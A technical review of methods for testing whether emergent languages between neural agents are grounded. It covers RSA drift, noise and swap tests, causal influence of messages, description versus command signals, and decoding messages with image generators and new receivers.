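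Bouchacourt and Baroni measured the similarity between photographs of the same concept directly, because such pairs make up only about 0.2 per cent of the 10.6 million pairs and hardly affect the RSA score. They expressed similarity in standard deviations above the average pair. Photographs of the same concept scored 1.94 in the input but only 0.57 in the sender's space after the same-photograph game, the opposite of what categorical perception predicts. Photographs from the same broad class, such as mammals or furniture, fell from 0.61 to 0.30. After the different-photograph game, the score for concepts fell less, to 1.07, and the score for broad classes rose to 0.75. Giving the agents different photographs therefore preserved more of the conceptual structure, but photographs of the same concept were still much less similar in the sender's space than in the input.

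### Random noise and swapped targets

If the agents were comparing low-level properties, the content of the photographs should matter little. Bouchacourt and Baroni tested this by giving trained agents random numbers drawn from a normal distribution instead of photographs. The table gives the percentage of games won, where guessing would win 50 per cent.

| Trained on | Same photographs | Different photographs | Random noise |
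|---|---|---|---|
| Same photographs | 100 | 72 | 95 |
| Different photographs | 98 | 83 | 87 |

The pair trained on identical photographs did much better on noise than on two different pictures of the same concept. A pair that relied on words for concepts such as "beaver" and "bayonet" should have done the reverse. These figures come from the best run in each game, so each row describes a single pair of agents.

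A relational code, like the earlier code C, could work this way. The sender might calculate a weighted sum of each candidate's numbers, then send one symbol if the target's sum is higher and another if it is lower. It can calculate this sum for noise as well as for a photograph. Two avocados could get very different sums while a cabin and a telephone got similar ones, and the agents would still win as long as they calculated the sums in the same way. This is only an illustration, since nobody has extracted such a rule from these agents.

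To look for comparison more directly, Bouchacourt and Baroni showed the sender each of 1,000 pairs of noise inputs twice, switching which input was the target. The sender's most probable symbol changed for more than 99 per cent of the pairs, whichever game the agents had trained on. The researchers took this as a sign that the sender compares the two inputs instead of describing the target alone.

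The swap result fits code C, whose symbol always changes when the target and the distractor trade places. But a code that names things would also change its symbol most of the time, because the new target would usually have a different name. With 100 names, two random inputs would have different names at most 99 per cent of the time, which happens when the sender spreads the names evenly over all inputs. With 43 names, the number of symbols that Lazaridou and colleagues' informed sender used in one comparable run, the limit would be about 98 per cent. The observed rate is only slightly above both limits. A better test would keep the target and change only the distractor.

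Results with small vocabularies give stronger support to the relational reading. Bouchacourt and Baroni saw the same patterns with as few as 2 symbols. With 2 symbols, a sender that gave each object a fixed symbol could win at most about 75 per cent of games. Dessì and colleagues point out that the sender's design biases it towards comparing the target and the distractor, because its filters process them together. The swap result may therefore reflect this kind of sender more than referential games in general.

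### Drift in newer agents

Kouwenhoven, van Dijk and colleagues (2024), in *The Curious Case of Representational Alignment*, tested whether the drift also occurs in a more typical design. Their speaker saw only the target and could send up to two symbols from a vocabulary of 40. The inputs came from DINOv2, a vision network trained without labels. The agents trained on 960 photographs of everyday scenes. The results are averages over 15 runs.

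During training, the agents' internal representations became more similar to each other and less similar to the inputs, as in the 2018 study. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found this with all 42 combinations of vocabulary size and message length they tried, although larger vocabularies reduced the drift away from the inputs. They also found it with inputs from two other vision networks, ResNet and CLIP. The drift was largest with CLIP, which had been trained on photographs paired with text. The agents again communicated about noise with better-than-chance accuracy.

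A speaker that can't see the distractor can't use a relational code, so comparing the target with the distractor can't be the only cause of drift. The game itself may be another cause. Kouwenhoven and colleagues drew each distractor from the same category as the target, so a word for the category would not have helped the listener. The game therefore rewarded the use of other features, whether or not people would recognise them.

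Kouwenhoven and colleagues also found that pairs whose internal representations agreed more had higher topographic similarity, with a correlation of 0.838. They suggest that well-structured messages make it easier for the listener to match the speaker's representations, so topographic similarity may partly be an indirect measure of agreement between agents. If so, a change to the game that raises topographic similarity may have helped the agents converge without improving what their messages convey about the pictures. The correlation alone does not establish this, because topographic similarity was about as closely related to success on unseen photographs (0.856). Pairs that learned the game better may therefore have scored higher on both agreement and topographic similarity.

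### Keeping agents close to the input

An obvious remedy is to penalise the drift. Kouwenhoven and colleagues added this term to the quantity that training minimises:

L = (1 − RSA between speaker and listener) + (1 − RSA between speaker and input) + (1 − RSA between listener and input)

The first part alone would not be enough, since the agents' representations already matched each other while becoming less similar to the input. With all three parts, both agents' representations stayed similar to the input, the agents won as often as before, and their topographic similarity rose.

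The penalty did not clearly improve the agents' messages. Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested the agents on Winoground, a set of picture pairs whose captions use the same words in different arrangements, such as a tree that smashed into a car and a car that smashed into a tree. The penalty did not improve success on these pairs, and the agents still beat chance on noise. It constrains the lists of numbers inside the agents but does not directly constrain the symbols they send. Representations that mirror the input are evidently not enough to make the messages describe how objects relate.

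Ohmer, Marino and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games*, had used a different safeguard. Their agents could adjust their whole vision networks while playing, which might have left them able to see only what the game rewarded. To prevent this, they also kept training the networks to classify the objects into 64 classes, which differed in colour, size and shape. When the agents' code divided the objects along one of these attributes, their networks came to represent that attribute more accurately and the two agents' representations became more alike. Convergence between agents can therefore accompany better perception. However, people had defined the 64 classes by the same three attributes that decided the game, so the classification task supplied much of the conceptual structure.

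A more recent approach removes the shared reward. In *Emergent Communication between Heterogeneous Visual Agents through Decentralized Learning*, the listener scores the speaker's message and one of its own by how well each fits its view of the picture. It always accepts the speaker's message if that fits better, and sometimes if it fits worse, then learns from the message it kept. The vision networks stay fixed. Agents with identical vision networks produced messages with very similar structure (an RSA of 0.94), and 75.5 per cent of the time one agent could pick the right photograph out of ten from the other's message.

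In a version with two different vision networks, agents that accepted every message, without the listener's own check, still reached an RSA of 0.77 between their messages. But they used only 3.5 distinct messages on average for 5,000 photographs, and retrieval fell from 62 per cent with the check to 16 per cent without it. Agreement between agents is thus a poor sign of grounding, since they can agree by using the same few messages for many different images.

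### Whether the input is the right standard

The input space comes from a trained network, and another network would have arranged the photographs differently. Ohmer and colleagues changed a vision network's arrangement through its training labels. The label for a picture of a tiny red cylinder, for example, gave 40 per cent to its own class and split the other 60 per cent evenly among the 15 other classes of red object. As a result, the network placed red objects close together in its representations. Comparing agents with this network would make a colour code look well grounded, but not a shape code.

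Networks can disagree just as much without being deliberately biased. In the 2026 study of agents with different visual systems, two DINOv2 networks of different sizes had an RSA of only 0.42 with each other, and the larger one had an RSA of 0.07 with a network trained by another method. Bouchacourt and Baroni's agents had an RSA of 0.33 with their input, measured on different photographs, which is not obviously low by comparison. That score alone therefore can't show that the agents' representations had stopped reflecting the pictures.

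One reply is to build the comparison space from a theory instead of a network, for example by making all animals similar to one another and different from all objects. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) calls this hypothesis-driven RSA. Bouchacourt and Baroni's check of same-concept photographs is similar, since it relies on human concepts to decide which photographs belong together, and its result was also unfavorable to the agents. This approach brings back the labels that RSA was supposed to avoid, but its assumptions are explicit. The noise test doesn't need a comparison space.

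Another objection to RSA is that it examines agents' internal representations, while a language consists of messages. A sender could represent photographs in an odd arrangement and still use one symbol for all dogs. Researchers can answer this by applying RSA to the messages. In the 2026 study, the RSA between one agent's messages and the other agent's visual space was 0.16 when the two had identical vision networks, compared with 0.08 for agents that did not communicate. The messages followed the visual similarities only weakly, but they were enough to identify the right photograph among ten three times out of four.

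RSA counts every pair of photographs, including pairs whose similarity or difference a good language need not reflect. *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication* makes a related point about topographic similarity. Pictures with similar messages should be alike, but pictures with different messages need not differ, since people can describe one picture in several ways. A low RSA between messages and images is therefore weak evidence against grounding. In Bouchacourt and Baroni's study, the direct evidence about the messages comes from the noise and swap tests.

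Agents that succeed on noise might have that ability in addition to concepts, just as a person who knows the word "dog" can also say which of two random patterns is darker at the top. Some results fit this reading. The agents that Kouwenhoven and colleagues kept close to the input still communicated about noise. In the 2021 experiment by Dessì and colleagues, one pair that could communicate about noise also had symbols with some link to the photographs' categories. But the pair that did best on noise showed no such link, so codes that work well on noise may carry little information about categories.

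The success of Bouchacourt and Baroni's agents on noise is harder to interpret as an extra ability on top of their ordinary one. The pair trained on identical photographs won 95 per cent of games on noise but only 72 per cent with different pictures of the same concepts. Whatever that pair knew about concepts contributed less to its success than the properties it could also find in noise.

It is also unsafe to infer that agents communicate about concepts because they fail on noise. In *Referential communication in heterogeneous communities of pre-trained visual deep networks* (Mahaut, Franzon and colleagues, 2023), the agents had fixed vision networks of several types and exchanged lists of 64 numbers instead of symbols. All pairs performed at chance on noise. One feature that Mahaut and colleagues extracted from the messages seemed to stand for black dogs on white backgrounds, across breeds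 and even in a drawing. When they looked for the same feature in photographs of places, they found people in black clothing and killer whales against pale backgrounds. The feature may have combined "dark" and "on white" with something dog-like, with only the first two carrying over to images outside the training pictures.

Agents can also fail on noise because their vision networks cannot tell one noise picture from another. Dessì et al. and Mahaut et al. fed noise pictures through the vision network. Bouchacourt and Baroni describe their noise as vectors scaled like the agents' usual inputs, which suggests it bypassed that network. This difference might explain why the informed sender succeeded on noise in Bouchacourt and Baroni's experiment but stayed at chance in Dessì et al.'s, although Dessì et al. also used 127 distractors instead of one.

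## Altering messages in games where agents act

Noise and swapped targets change what the agents see. Researchers can also change the message itself and record what the receiver does. They rarely need to in a standard referential game, because success well above chance already shows that the receiver uses the symbol. In a situated game, agents also act on their surroundings or on each other, for example by moving, collecting things or choosing tools, and they can do fairly well without messages. A symbol can then correlate closely with the environment even though the other agent ignores it.

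Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, therefore distinguish positive signalling from positive listening. Positive signalling means that an agent's messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. Positive listening means that at least one message makes the receiver act differently than it would with an empty message. Purity, mutual information with labels and context independence all measure signalling. Lowe and colleagues reviewed the measures then in use and found only one designed to detect listening.

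### Messages without listeners

Lowe and colleagues used matrix games, in which each agent has a table of its rewards for every combination of actions. Both agents saw both tables. One agent sent a symbol, the other replied with a symbol, and then both acted at the same time. Each agent had two, four or eight actions, and the vocabulary held 4, 6 or 10 symbols. The agents' interests only partly overlapped.

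When the rewards stayed the same in every round, the agents did not learn to communicate. When Lowe and colleagues drew new rewards each round, which made the partner's next move harder to predict, the agents' messages became correlated with their own actions. Speaker consistency, the mutual information between an agent's message and its next action, was at least 0.2 for the trained agents and less than 0.02 for random messages. In a log of the games, the agents would have appeared to be announcing their moves.

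To check, the researchers trained new agents that each received a random symbol instead of the one their partner had sent. They also trained agents without adjusting the part of the network that produces messages, and agents with separate networks for messages and actions. The table gives the speaker consistency.

| Training | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
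| Random symbols delivered | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Message output never trained | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| Separate networks | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The messages correlated with actions just as strongly when no agent could read them, and the agents earned about the same rewards. This happened because the network produced messages and actions from the same final layer, which had to sort situations by the action they called for. A message output attached to that layer sorts situations in much the same way, even if its weights are random.

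The agents also had little reason to listen to each other. Lowe and colleagues trained a separate network to predict an agent's action, and the network was barely less accurate without that agent's message, because it could already predict the action from the reward tables.

### Causal influence of communication

To measure listening directly, Lowe and colleagues proposed the causal influence of communication (CIC). The calculation has four steps:

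1. Set up a round and keep everything else the receiver observes fixed.
2. Give the receiver each possible symbol in turn and record how likely it is to take each action.
3. Calculate the mutual information between symbol and action within that round, Σ p(a, m) log [p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m))]. Here p(a, m) is the probability of symbol m times the probability of action a given that symbol.
4. Average over many rounds.

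Suppose there are two equally likely symbols and two actions, left and right. In one round the receiver goes left with probability 0.9 after symbol 1. When the researcher replaces this with symbol 2, the probability falls to 0.1. Averaged over the two symbols, left and right are equally likely. The two common symbol-action pairs each contribute 0.45 × log₂(0.45/0.25) ≈ 0.38 bits, and the two rare ones each contribute 0.05 × log₂(0.05/0.25) ≈ −0.12 bits. The influence is about 0.53 bits. If the probability of going left had stayed at 0.9 after the swap, the influence would have been 0, however closely the symbols matched the sender's own moves.

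The effect of a message has to be calculated within a single round. Suppose a sender truthfully announces its action and the receiver makes the best reply, which depends on that round's reward tables. Over many rounds, the receiver responds to symbol 1 with left as often as with right. Instantaneous coordination, the older measure of listening, pools all the rounds, so it is 0 even though the receiver uses every announcement.

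In Lowe and colleagues' games, the message had practically no effect in 89 per cent of rounds with two actions and in 99.9 per cent of rounds with eight. The average scores were at most 0.022 above the minimum of the published scale. They look high, at 1.41 to 2.30, because that scale starts at the natural logarithm of the number of symbols, although the formula gives 0 for no influence.

The formula can also miss the receiver's responses to symbols, because it weights each symbol by how often the sender would use it in that round. If the sender always uses the same symbol in a given situation, the score is 0 even if the receiver would respond to all the other symbols. Giving all symbols equal weight solves this.

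### What to put in the message's place

To test whether communication helps agents, Lowe and colleagues recommend training a second pair without a channel and comparing the two pairs' performance. They warn against cutting the channel of a trained pair, because a network that has always received symbols may fail on an empty input even if the symbols carried no information.

Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, replaced the message with one that the same sender had produced for a different problem. Their agents were language models that sent internal lists of numbers instead of symbols. On a set of 60 competition mathematics problems, the messages raised the smaller model's accuracy by 15 points, but messages about the wrong problem still raised it by 8.3. The remaining 6.7 points came from what the message conveyed about the problem. On school arithmetic, receiving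 any message lowered accuracy by 6.2 points and the right content raised it by 5.2, so a comparison with silence alone would have shown only the net change of −1 point.

The measured effect of altering a message can depend heavily on what replaces it. In *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026), receivers judged their partner's state more accurately with the sender's real update than with silence. On a noisy channel, however, the update was not clearly better than the sender's outdated intention.

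*When Numbers Start Talking* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2026) used random numbers as a control. Pairs of language models played games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma and could exchange only bare numbers. When the researchers told the agents to communicate, a receiver's choice depended on the numbers in 21 of 60 one-shot tests. When the numbers came from a random generator, the choice depended on them in none of 53 tests. But the choice also depended on the numbers in 23 of 57 tests in which the agents produced them without being told to communicate. A message's influence on the receiver is therefore not evidence that the sender meant to convey something. The researchers also did not swap messages within a round to test for dependence. One agent wrote its numbers after reading the other's, so an agent's choice may have followed its own message, which its partner had echoed.

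### Choosing a tool for a fruit

In *Miss Tools and Mr Fruit* (Bouchacourt and Baroni, 2019), one agent receives a fruit and the other receives two tools. Each fruit or tool is a list of properties, such as "has a pit" or "has a blade". The agents take turns, and on each turn an agent either sends one of 10 symbols or picks a tool, which ends the game. Both agents earn a reward if the tool is the better one for the fruit. For a peach, an axe is the right choice if the other tool is a hammer, but not if it is a spoon. The roles are random in every game, so each agent learns both.

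Agents without a channel chose the better tool 88.5 per cent of the time, because some tools are useful for most fruits. With a channel they reached 97.4 per cent, and 95.3 per cent on kinds of fruit they had not met in training. (These agents could remember earlier turns. Those without memory gained more from the channel, rising from 84.8 to 96.9 per cent.)

Bouchacourt and Baroni measured listening with a score they called message effect. They kept the receiver's fruit or tools and its memory fixed, and compared its response to the real symbol with its average response to 10 symbols drawn uniformly at random. The response included its choice and its next message. They counted a game as two-way communication if each agent had clearly influenced the other at least once. This was true of 78 per cent of games when the agents had the channel and memory, and of 4 per cent when they blocked the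 messages.

These scores are better evidence of whether influence occurred than of how strong it was. Some averages reach 5.0, although a comparison with all 10 symbols could give at most 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10). The random draws must sometimes have left out the real symbol, which inflates the score.

To find out what the messages conveyed, Bouchacourt and Baroni trained separate networks to name the fruit and the tools from the symbols in successful games. The table gives their accuracy in per cent.

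| Messages used | Fruit | Tool 1 | Tool 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents' | 37 | 31 | 24 |
| Fruit holder's only | 37 | 23 | 17 |
| Tool holder's only | 14 | 32 | 25 |
| None (guessing from frequencies) | 6 | 9 | 8 |

Each agent mostly conveyed information about its own objects. The fruit holder's messages also gave some information about the tools. This may be because it was responding to the tool holder's messages, or because certain fruits and tools tend to occur together in games the agents win.

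The two agents did not speak the same language, however. When Bouchacourt and Baroni made one agent play against a copy of itself, success fell to 67 per cent, well below the score of agents with no channel. A network trained to read conversations in which agent A held the fruit did no better than guessing when agent B held it. Bouchacourt and Baroni call these private codes idiolects. The game gives the agents no reason to share a code, though Bouchacourt and Baroni had expected that identical designs and interchangeable roles might lead them to one. Agent A reads only B's symbols and B reads only A's, so two one-way codes work as well as a common one. Symbol 4 could go with apples when A sends it and with plums when B does. Pooling the two agents' messages before comparing them with labels would make both codes look less grounded than they are. Bouchacourt and Baroni suggest that larger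 groups of agents, or agents that also receive their own messages, might arrive at a common code.

### Pong and collecting games

Wolff, Mayer and colleagues (2024), in *Bidirectional Emergent Language in Situated Environments*, studied games that continue for many time steps. In their version of Pong, two agents must stop two balls from getting past them. In a collecting game, two agents must reach targets before time runs out. Neither agent can see its partner, so both may go for the same ball or target and miss the other one. Both agents run the same network, so they can't develop separate idiolects. With a communication channel, the average reward rose from about 25 to over 100 in Pong, and from about 10 to as much as 40 in the collecting game.

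At every time step, Wolff and colleagues replaced the incoming message with each alternative and recorded the largest change in the agent's action probabilities. The message had almost no effect most of the time, but a large effect in spikes lasting a few steps. They checked this by replacing messages with noise only at the sensitive steps, only at the others, or throughout. The table shows how many steps a game lasted on average before the agents missed something.

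| Game | No noise | Noise at insensitive steps | Noise at sensitive steps | Noise throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, 1 symbol | 844 | 803 | 444 | 460 |
| Collecting, 1 symbol | 231 | 256 | 47 | 47 |
| Collecting, 4 symbols | 99 | 85 | 83 | 76 |

With one symbol per message, noise at the sensitive steps did as much damage as noise at every step, and noise at the other steps did little damage. The agents therefore relied on messages only when they needed to coordinate, even though sending them carried no penalty. With four symbols in the collecting game, the agents played worse and the pattern largely disappeared.

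Wolff and colleagues then trained networks to test their guesses about what the messages conveyed. In Pong, networks given only the messages identified which agent was higher up the screen 68 to 72 per cent of the time, where guessing should give about 50. In the collecting game, networks given only the messages, which were one to three symbols long, predicted each agent's target about 78 per cent of the time. Adding one agent's observations raised accuracy to between 88 and 96 per cent across the two games, but the researchers did not test the observations without the messages, so it is unknown how much the messages contributed to that accuracy.

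### Describing a state or commanding an act

A message that reveals who will take which target could mean "I am taking the left one" or "take the right one". Lewis distinguished signals that something is so from signals to do something, and called a signal neutral if both readings fit. He told the two kinds apart by which player has to deliberate. A signal is a description if the receiver must work out what to do from the sender's report, and a command if the sender works it out and the receiver simply does it.

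Huttegger's *Evolutionary Explanations of Indicatives and Imperatives* (2007) applies this to the alarm calls of vervet monkeys. When the monkeys hear the snake call, they stand up and look around before deciding what to do, so the call could be a description. When they hear the leopard call, they run up trees at once, so it could be a command. Lewis's criterion has trouble with such mixtures because, according to *The Information in Emotion Communication* (2020), it gives every signal in a system the same status.

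Huttegger's solution was to make deliberation part of the game. In one state, the sender must deliberate and the receiver must act at once. In the other, these roles are reversed. One signal can then serve as a command and the other as a description. Chen (2025), in *Marking Indicatives and Imperatives*, reports two objections. The linguist Michael Franke points out that linguists do not identify commands by finding out who deliberated. The philosopher Kevin Zollman notes that both signals still carry complete information about the state and the act.

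Zollman instead classifies signals by the information they carry. A signal describes if it fully reveals the state but not the act, and commands if it fully reveals the act but not the state. In the umbrella game, signal 0 reveals both the state (rain) and the act (umbrella), so it neither describes nor commands. Zollman therefore added a second receiver. In one state the first receiver must go left and the second right, and in the other state they must swap. The sender can send both receivers the same symbol and let each work out its part. The symbol then carries 1 bit about the state and, averaged over the receivers, 0 bits about the act. Alternatively, the sender can send one symbol to whoever should go left and another to whoever should go right. Each symbol then carries 1 bit about the act and 0 about the state.

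Chen gets both order-like and report-like signals into one code with a single receiver. The sender's message has two parts, and the receiver can see a feature of the world that the sender can't. That feature only sometimes affects which act is right. One part of the message can therefore come to mark whether the receiver can act on the rest alone, as with an order, or must also check the feature, as with a report. Chen concedes that one could read this marker as just another description.

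In the games of Zollman and Chen, the right act depends partly on something the message doesn't convey, such as the receiver's role or its own observations. Researchers can therefore keep the message fixed and change the receiver's situation. The message works like a description if the receiver adapts its act to the new situation, and like a command if the act stays the same. The truthful announcer's messages in the matrix games would count as descriptions, since the same announcement leads to different replies under different reward tables.

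The fruit game allows a similar test, although Bouchacourt and Baroni did not run it. The fruit holder can't see the tools, so its opening message can't mean "take the first tool", but it could still mean "apple" or "use something sharp". Giving the sender two different fruits that need the same kind of tool would help separate these meanings. Wolff and colleagues could also have run this kind of test in their games, but they measured how much a swapped message changed an agent's actions, not whether the agent followed the message when its own observations favoured a different action.

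A standard referential game seldom separates descriptions from instructions. "This is a dog" and "pick the dog" lead to the same choice in every round. Shuffling the photographs rules out "pick the left one", but the dog is still the right choice whenever it is the target. Franke (2012), in *On assertoric and directive signals and the evolution of dynamic meaning*, accordingly describes the meanings that evolve in Lewis's games as hybrids of assertions and directives. If the receiver learned privately, in each round, whether to pick the target or avoid it, a symbol that meant "dog" would be useful in both kinds of round, while one that meant "pick the dog" would be useful only when the receiver had to pick the target.

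## Decoding messages without the original agents

Swapping messages shows whether a receiver uses them, but that receiver learned alongside the sender, and the two may share habits that no outsider could pick up. In another kind of test, a newcomer takes the receiver's place. It studies many messages alongside their pictures, then gets new messages alone. If it can work out what was in the new pictures, the messages must carry information about the pictures that doesn't depend on the original sender and receiver.

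The new agent that decodes the messages is usually another neural network, and its abilities strongly affect the results. A network already trained to recognize streets and giraffes can get much more from a vague message than one with no prior training.

### Rebuilding photographs

EmCom-Diffusion, which Omoto and Taniguchi published in July 2026, uses an image generator to measure visual reflection, the extent to which messages preserve information about their images that can be recovered without the pair of agents that produced them. By their formal definition, a language has high visual reflection if some independent decoder can map its messages back to the visual content of the images. The definition covers any possible decoder, but a test can only try particular ones, so a low score may result from the decoder rather than the language.

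The procedure has five steps:

1. Train a sender and a receiver in a referential game on 118,287 photographs from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. The sender sees only the target and sends 8 symbols from a vocabulary of 256. The receiver picks the target out of 128 photographs.
2. Discard the receiver and have the sender produce one message for every photograph.
3. Fine-tune Stable Diffusion v1.5, a generator that normally turns English text into pictures, on pairs of photographs and messages. The generator works by removing noise from an image step by step, with the text as a guide. Training therefore adds noise to a photograph and adjusts the generator until the message helps it remove that noise.
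4. Give the generator the messages for 5,000 photographs that neither it nor the agents met in training, and let it draw one picture per message.
5. Compare each drawing with the original photograph. A separate vision network turns both into lists of numbers, and the score is the average cosine similarity between the two lists.

For the emergent language, the only layer the appendix lists as trained in step 3 is the one that represents the 256 symbols. In effect, the generator learns 256 new symbols and keeps what it had already learned about how things look.

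Omoto and Taniguchi compared the emergent language with three other inputs: random symbols, a single message reused for every photograph, and captions that people had written for the photographs. The first two give the generator no information about a particular image.

| Input to the generator | DINOv2 | CLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human captions | 0.438 | 0.726 | 0.730 |
| Emergent language | 0.247 | 0.638 | 0.642 |
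| Random symbols | 0.022 | 0.485 | 0.493 |
| One fixed message | 0.031 | 0.492 | 0.499 |

Each column gives scores from a different vision network, which compares the drawings with the originals. With all three networks, the emergent language scores well above the uninformative messages and below the captions. The raw scores mean little without these reference points, since even drawings unrelated to the original score about 0.49 with CLIP. The emergent language scores 54 per cent of the way from random symbols to human captions with DINOv2, and 63 per cent with CLIP.

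Omoto and Taniguchi stress the DINOv2 result because that network learned from images alone. But the sender also processes photographs with a DINOv2 network, of the same size as the one used for scoring. The sender can describe only what that network encodes, so the comparison may favour the sender. CLIP and SigLIP agree with the DINOv2 result, so this is unlikely to account for all of it.

The human captions are also a reference point, but they don't set an upper limit on performance. Comparing them directly with the emergent messages is unfair because Stable Diffusion could already interpret English prompts before the fine-tuning but had to learn the emergent symbols from scratch.

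### Tests against other measures

Omoto and Taniguchi then looked for visual content that other measures miss. In most of these tests, they chose a photograph and two candidates, one that looked similar to it and one that did not. They used EmCom-Diffusion to identify the similar one by comparing both candidates with the image generated from the first photograph's message, a task where guessing would be right half the time.

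The comparison with translation used candidate photographs whose captions were about equally similar to the first photograph's captions. This left less information for a method that first turns the message into English. When the captions were loosely matched, translation was right 73.6 per cent of the time and EmCom-Diffusion 70.8 per cent. With the tightest match, translation fell to 55.4 per cent and EmCom-Diffusion to 63.3 per cent. Some of what the generator drew was therefore visible in the photographs but absent from the captions. EmCom-Diffusion's accuracy also fell, which suggests that much of the rest was the kind of information captions contain.

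In the earlier test, where the candidates' messages were all equally far from the first message, topographic similarity did no better than chance. Concept-Best-Matching's accuracy fell from 69 to 55 per cent as that distance grew from one edit to three, while EmCom-Diffusion was right 78 to 80 per cent of the time at every distance.

Each of these tests makes a rival metric fail while the generator still works, which is good evidence that the messages contain information the rival metric does not capture. The tests are weaker evidence that EmCom-Diffusion would rank different emergent languages more accurately, because checking that would require many languages whose visual content is known in advance.

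The last comparison is of communication success, measured as the percentage of games in which the receiver found the target. Omoto and Taniguchi kept the sender, receiver and messages the same and changed only the candidates.

| Candidates | Random distractors | Most similar distractors | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 98.8 | 71.4 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 96.6 | 63.8 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 79.8 | 55.2 | 0.1 |
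| 5,000 | 49.8 | 50.8 | 0.02 |

With 5,000 candidates the two kinds of distractor coincide, because every photograph in the test set is a candidate. Omoto and Taniguchi conclude that success depends on the choice of distractors, so it can't be a stable measure of what a message contains. The same language can indeed look nearly perfect or mediocre, so success rates from different games aren't comparable. But 49.8 per cent among 5,000 photographs is about 2,500 times better than guessing, so the lower figure doesn't mean that the messages are poor. EmCom-Diffusion has no distractors, but the same drawings score 0.247 or 0.638 depending on which vision network compares them with the originals.

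### What the generator adds

A strong image generator can draw a convincing picture from very little information. *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026), a review of research on reconstructing what people see from recordings of their brain activity, describes the typical failure this causes. As the output depends less on the signal, it drifts towards a typical picture of whatever category the generator infers. The picture still looks realistic, and if the category is right, it can score well on the usual similarity measures.

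In *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024) shuffled brain recordings so that they no longer contained any information about what the person had seen. When they generated five pictures from each shuffled recording and kept the one closest to the true image, a selection procedure that an earlier study had used, the results still looked convincing.

Omoto and Taniguchi avoided this problem by generating one image per message and keeping every image. Their random and fixed messages also control for the generator's own contribution. They acknowledge that the generator rarely produced a degenerate image, even from random symbols. They also ran the generator eight times on each of 1,000 messages. The average CLIP distance was 0.259 between images from the same emergent message and 0.333 between images from different messages, compared with 0.176 and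 0.398 for human captions. The emergent messages influenced the images, but they left much more to chance than captions did.

Neither control rules out the possibility that the messages convey only the category. Messages that meant only "giraffe" or "tennis" would easily beat random symbols, because the generator would add the savanna or the court itself. Giving the generator only category names would show how much of the 0.247 this could explain, and Omoto and Taniguchi report no such test. Their comparison with Concept-Best-Matching partly addresses the question, since that method looks for category words and did worse. But its one-to-one dictionary also misses anything the sender expresses through combinations of symbols, which could explain the worse result.

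Choosing between two candidates is also a lenient test. Shirakawa and colleagues removed groups of images, such as all the skiing pictures, from a decoder's training and tested it on the missing group. Its accuracy at identifying the right group was often 0 per cent, yet it often beat chance when choosing between the true image and one random alternative.

A decoder that has less built-in knowledge of the world avoids some of these problems. *Emergent Communication between Heterogeneous Visual Agents through Decentralized Learning* uses a linear formula, which has no prior knowledge of what a typical giraffe looks like. The formula takes a list of which symbols occur in one agent's message and predicts the main features of the photograph, as the other agent's vision network represents them. On 5,000 new photographs, messages from agents with identical vision networks explained 0.312 of the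 variation in those features, after correcting for the result expected from shuffled data. For two moderately different networks the figure was 0.286, compared with 0.039 for a pair of the same kind that never communicated. However, a linear formula misses anything the agents express through combinations of symbols.

Omoto and Taniguchi list further limits. They tested only one kind of game and one collection of photographs, and they can't yet tell which kinds of content the messages preserve, such as the identity, arrangement or texture of objects. The score depends on both the messages and the fine-tuned generator, so another generator could recover different content.

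### Teaching the language to new receivers

*Emergent Communication at Scale* (Chaabouni, Strub and colleagues, 2022) measures how quickly and how well new receivers learn a finished language for a task other than the one it developed for. The paper calls this measure ease and transfer learning. According to the survey *Emergent Language*, it extends an older idea, ease of teaching, in which new receivers learn the language for its original task.

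Chaabouni and colleagues trained pairs of agents on a referential game with messages of 10 symbols from a vocabulary of 20. They then froze the sender and made it always choose its most probable symbols, so that each picture had one fixed message. Three new receivers per sender trained on these messages for 10,000 steps. With photographs of celebrities, the new tasks were to find the target among 4,096 faces, name the person, state 40 attributes such as glasses or blond hair, and redraw the face. The table gives the percentage of correct answers by the number of candidates in the original game.

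| Candidates in original game | Original receiver, new photographs | New receiver, finding the face | New receiver, naming the person | New receiver, attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 74.5 | 56.3 | 15.5 | 87.0 |
| 64 | 80.2 | 66.5 | 23.1 | 87.9 |
| 256 | 85.0 | 76.6 | 33.7 | 88.8 |
| 1,024 | 89.0 | 83.6 | 44.0 | 90.1 |

Harder games produced languages that were more useful to newcomers. The collection contains more than 10,000 people, so naming the right one 44 per cent of the time requires a lot of information. The attribute scores are less impressive than they look because many attributes are rare. Few of the celebrities are bald, for example, so a receiver that always answered "not bald" would be right about as often as the trained receivers, which scored 98.0 to 98.4 per cent.

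The redrawn faces were blurry because this receiver, like the one in a reconstruction game, did best by drawing the average of all faces that could have produced the message. The drawings reproduced gender, make-up and hair colour fairly well, but not smiles. When the original game had 1,024 candidates, some drawings also showed glasses or a head covering that were missing with 16 candidates, but the error fell by only 4 per cent, from 2,448 to 2,351.

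About half the faces in the collection are smiling, and in the attribute task new receivers judged correctly whether a face was smiling 84 per cent of the time. The messages therefore carried information about smiles that the drawings did not show, probably because a smile changes few pixels.

Across these experiments, scores on the new tasks had a correlation above 0.90 with the original pair's success on new photographs, compared with less than 0.1 for topographic similarity. Chaabouni and colleagues therefore recommend ease and transfer learning as the better measure for natural images. However, they varied the number of candidates, which probably produced the high correlation by improving both the new-task scores and the original pair's success.

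Chaabouni and colleagues also found that a more successful pair's language can be less useful to newcomers. Of ten single pairs trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the most successful found the target 97.6 per cent of the time, compared with an average of 96.1 per cent for all ten. But new receivers that had to name the category of the picture did worse with that pair's language than with any other in the comparison. They suggest that the pair had specialised too closely in its own game.

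Replacing the receiver at regular intervals during the original training did not make the languages easier to learn for new tasks, although an earlier study had proposed it as a way to make languages easier to teach.

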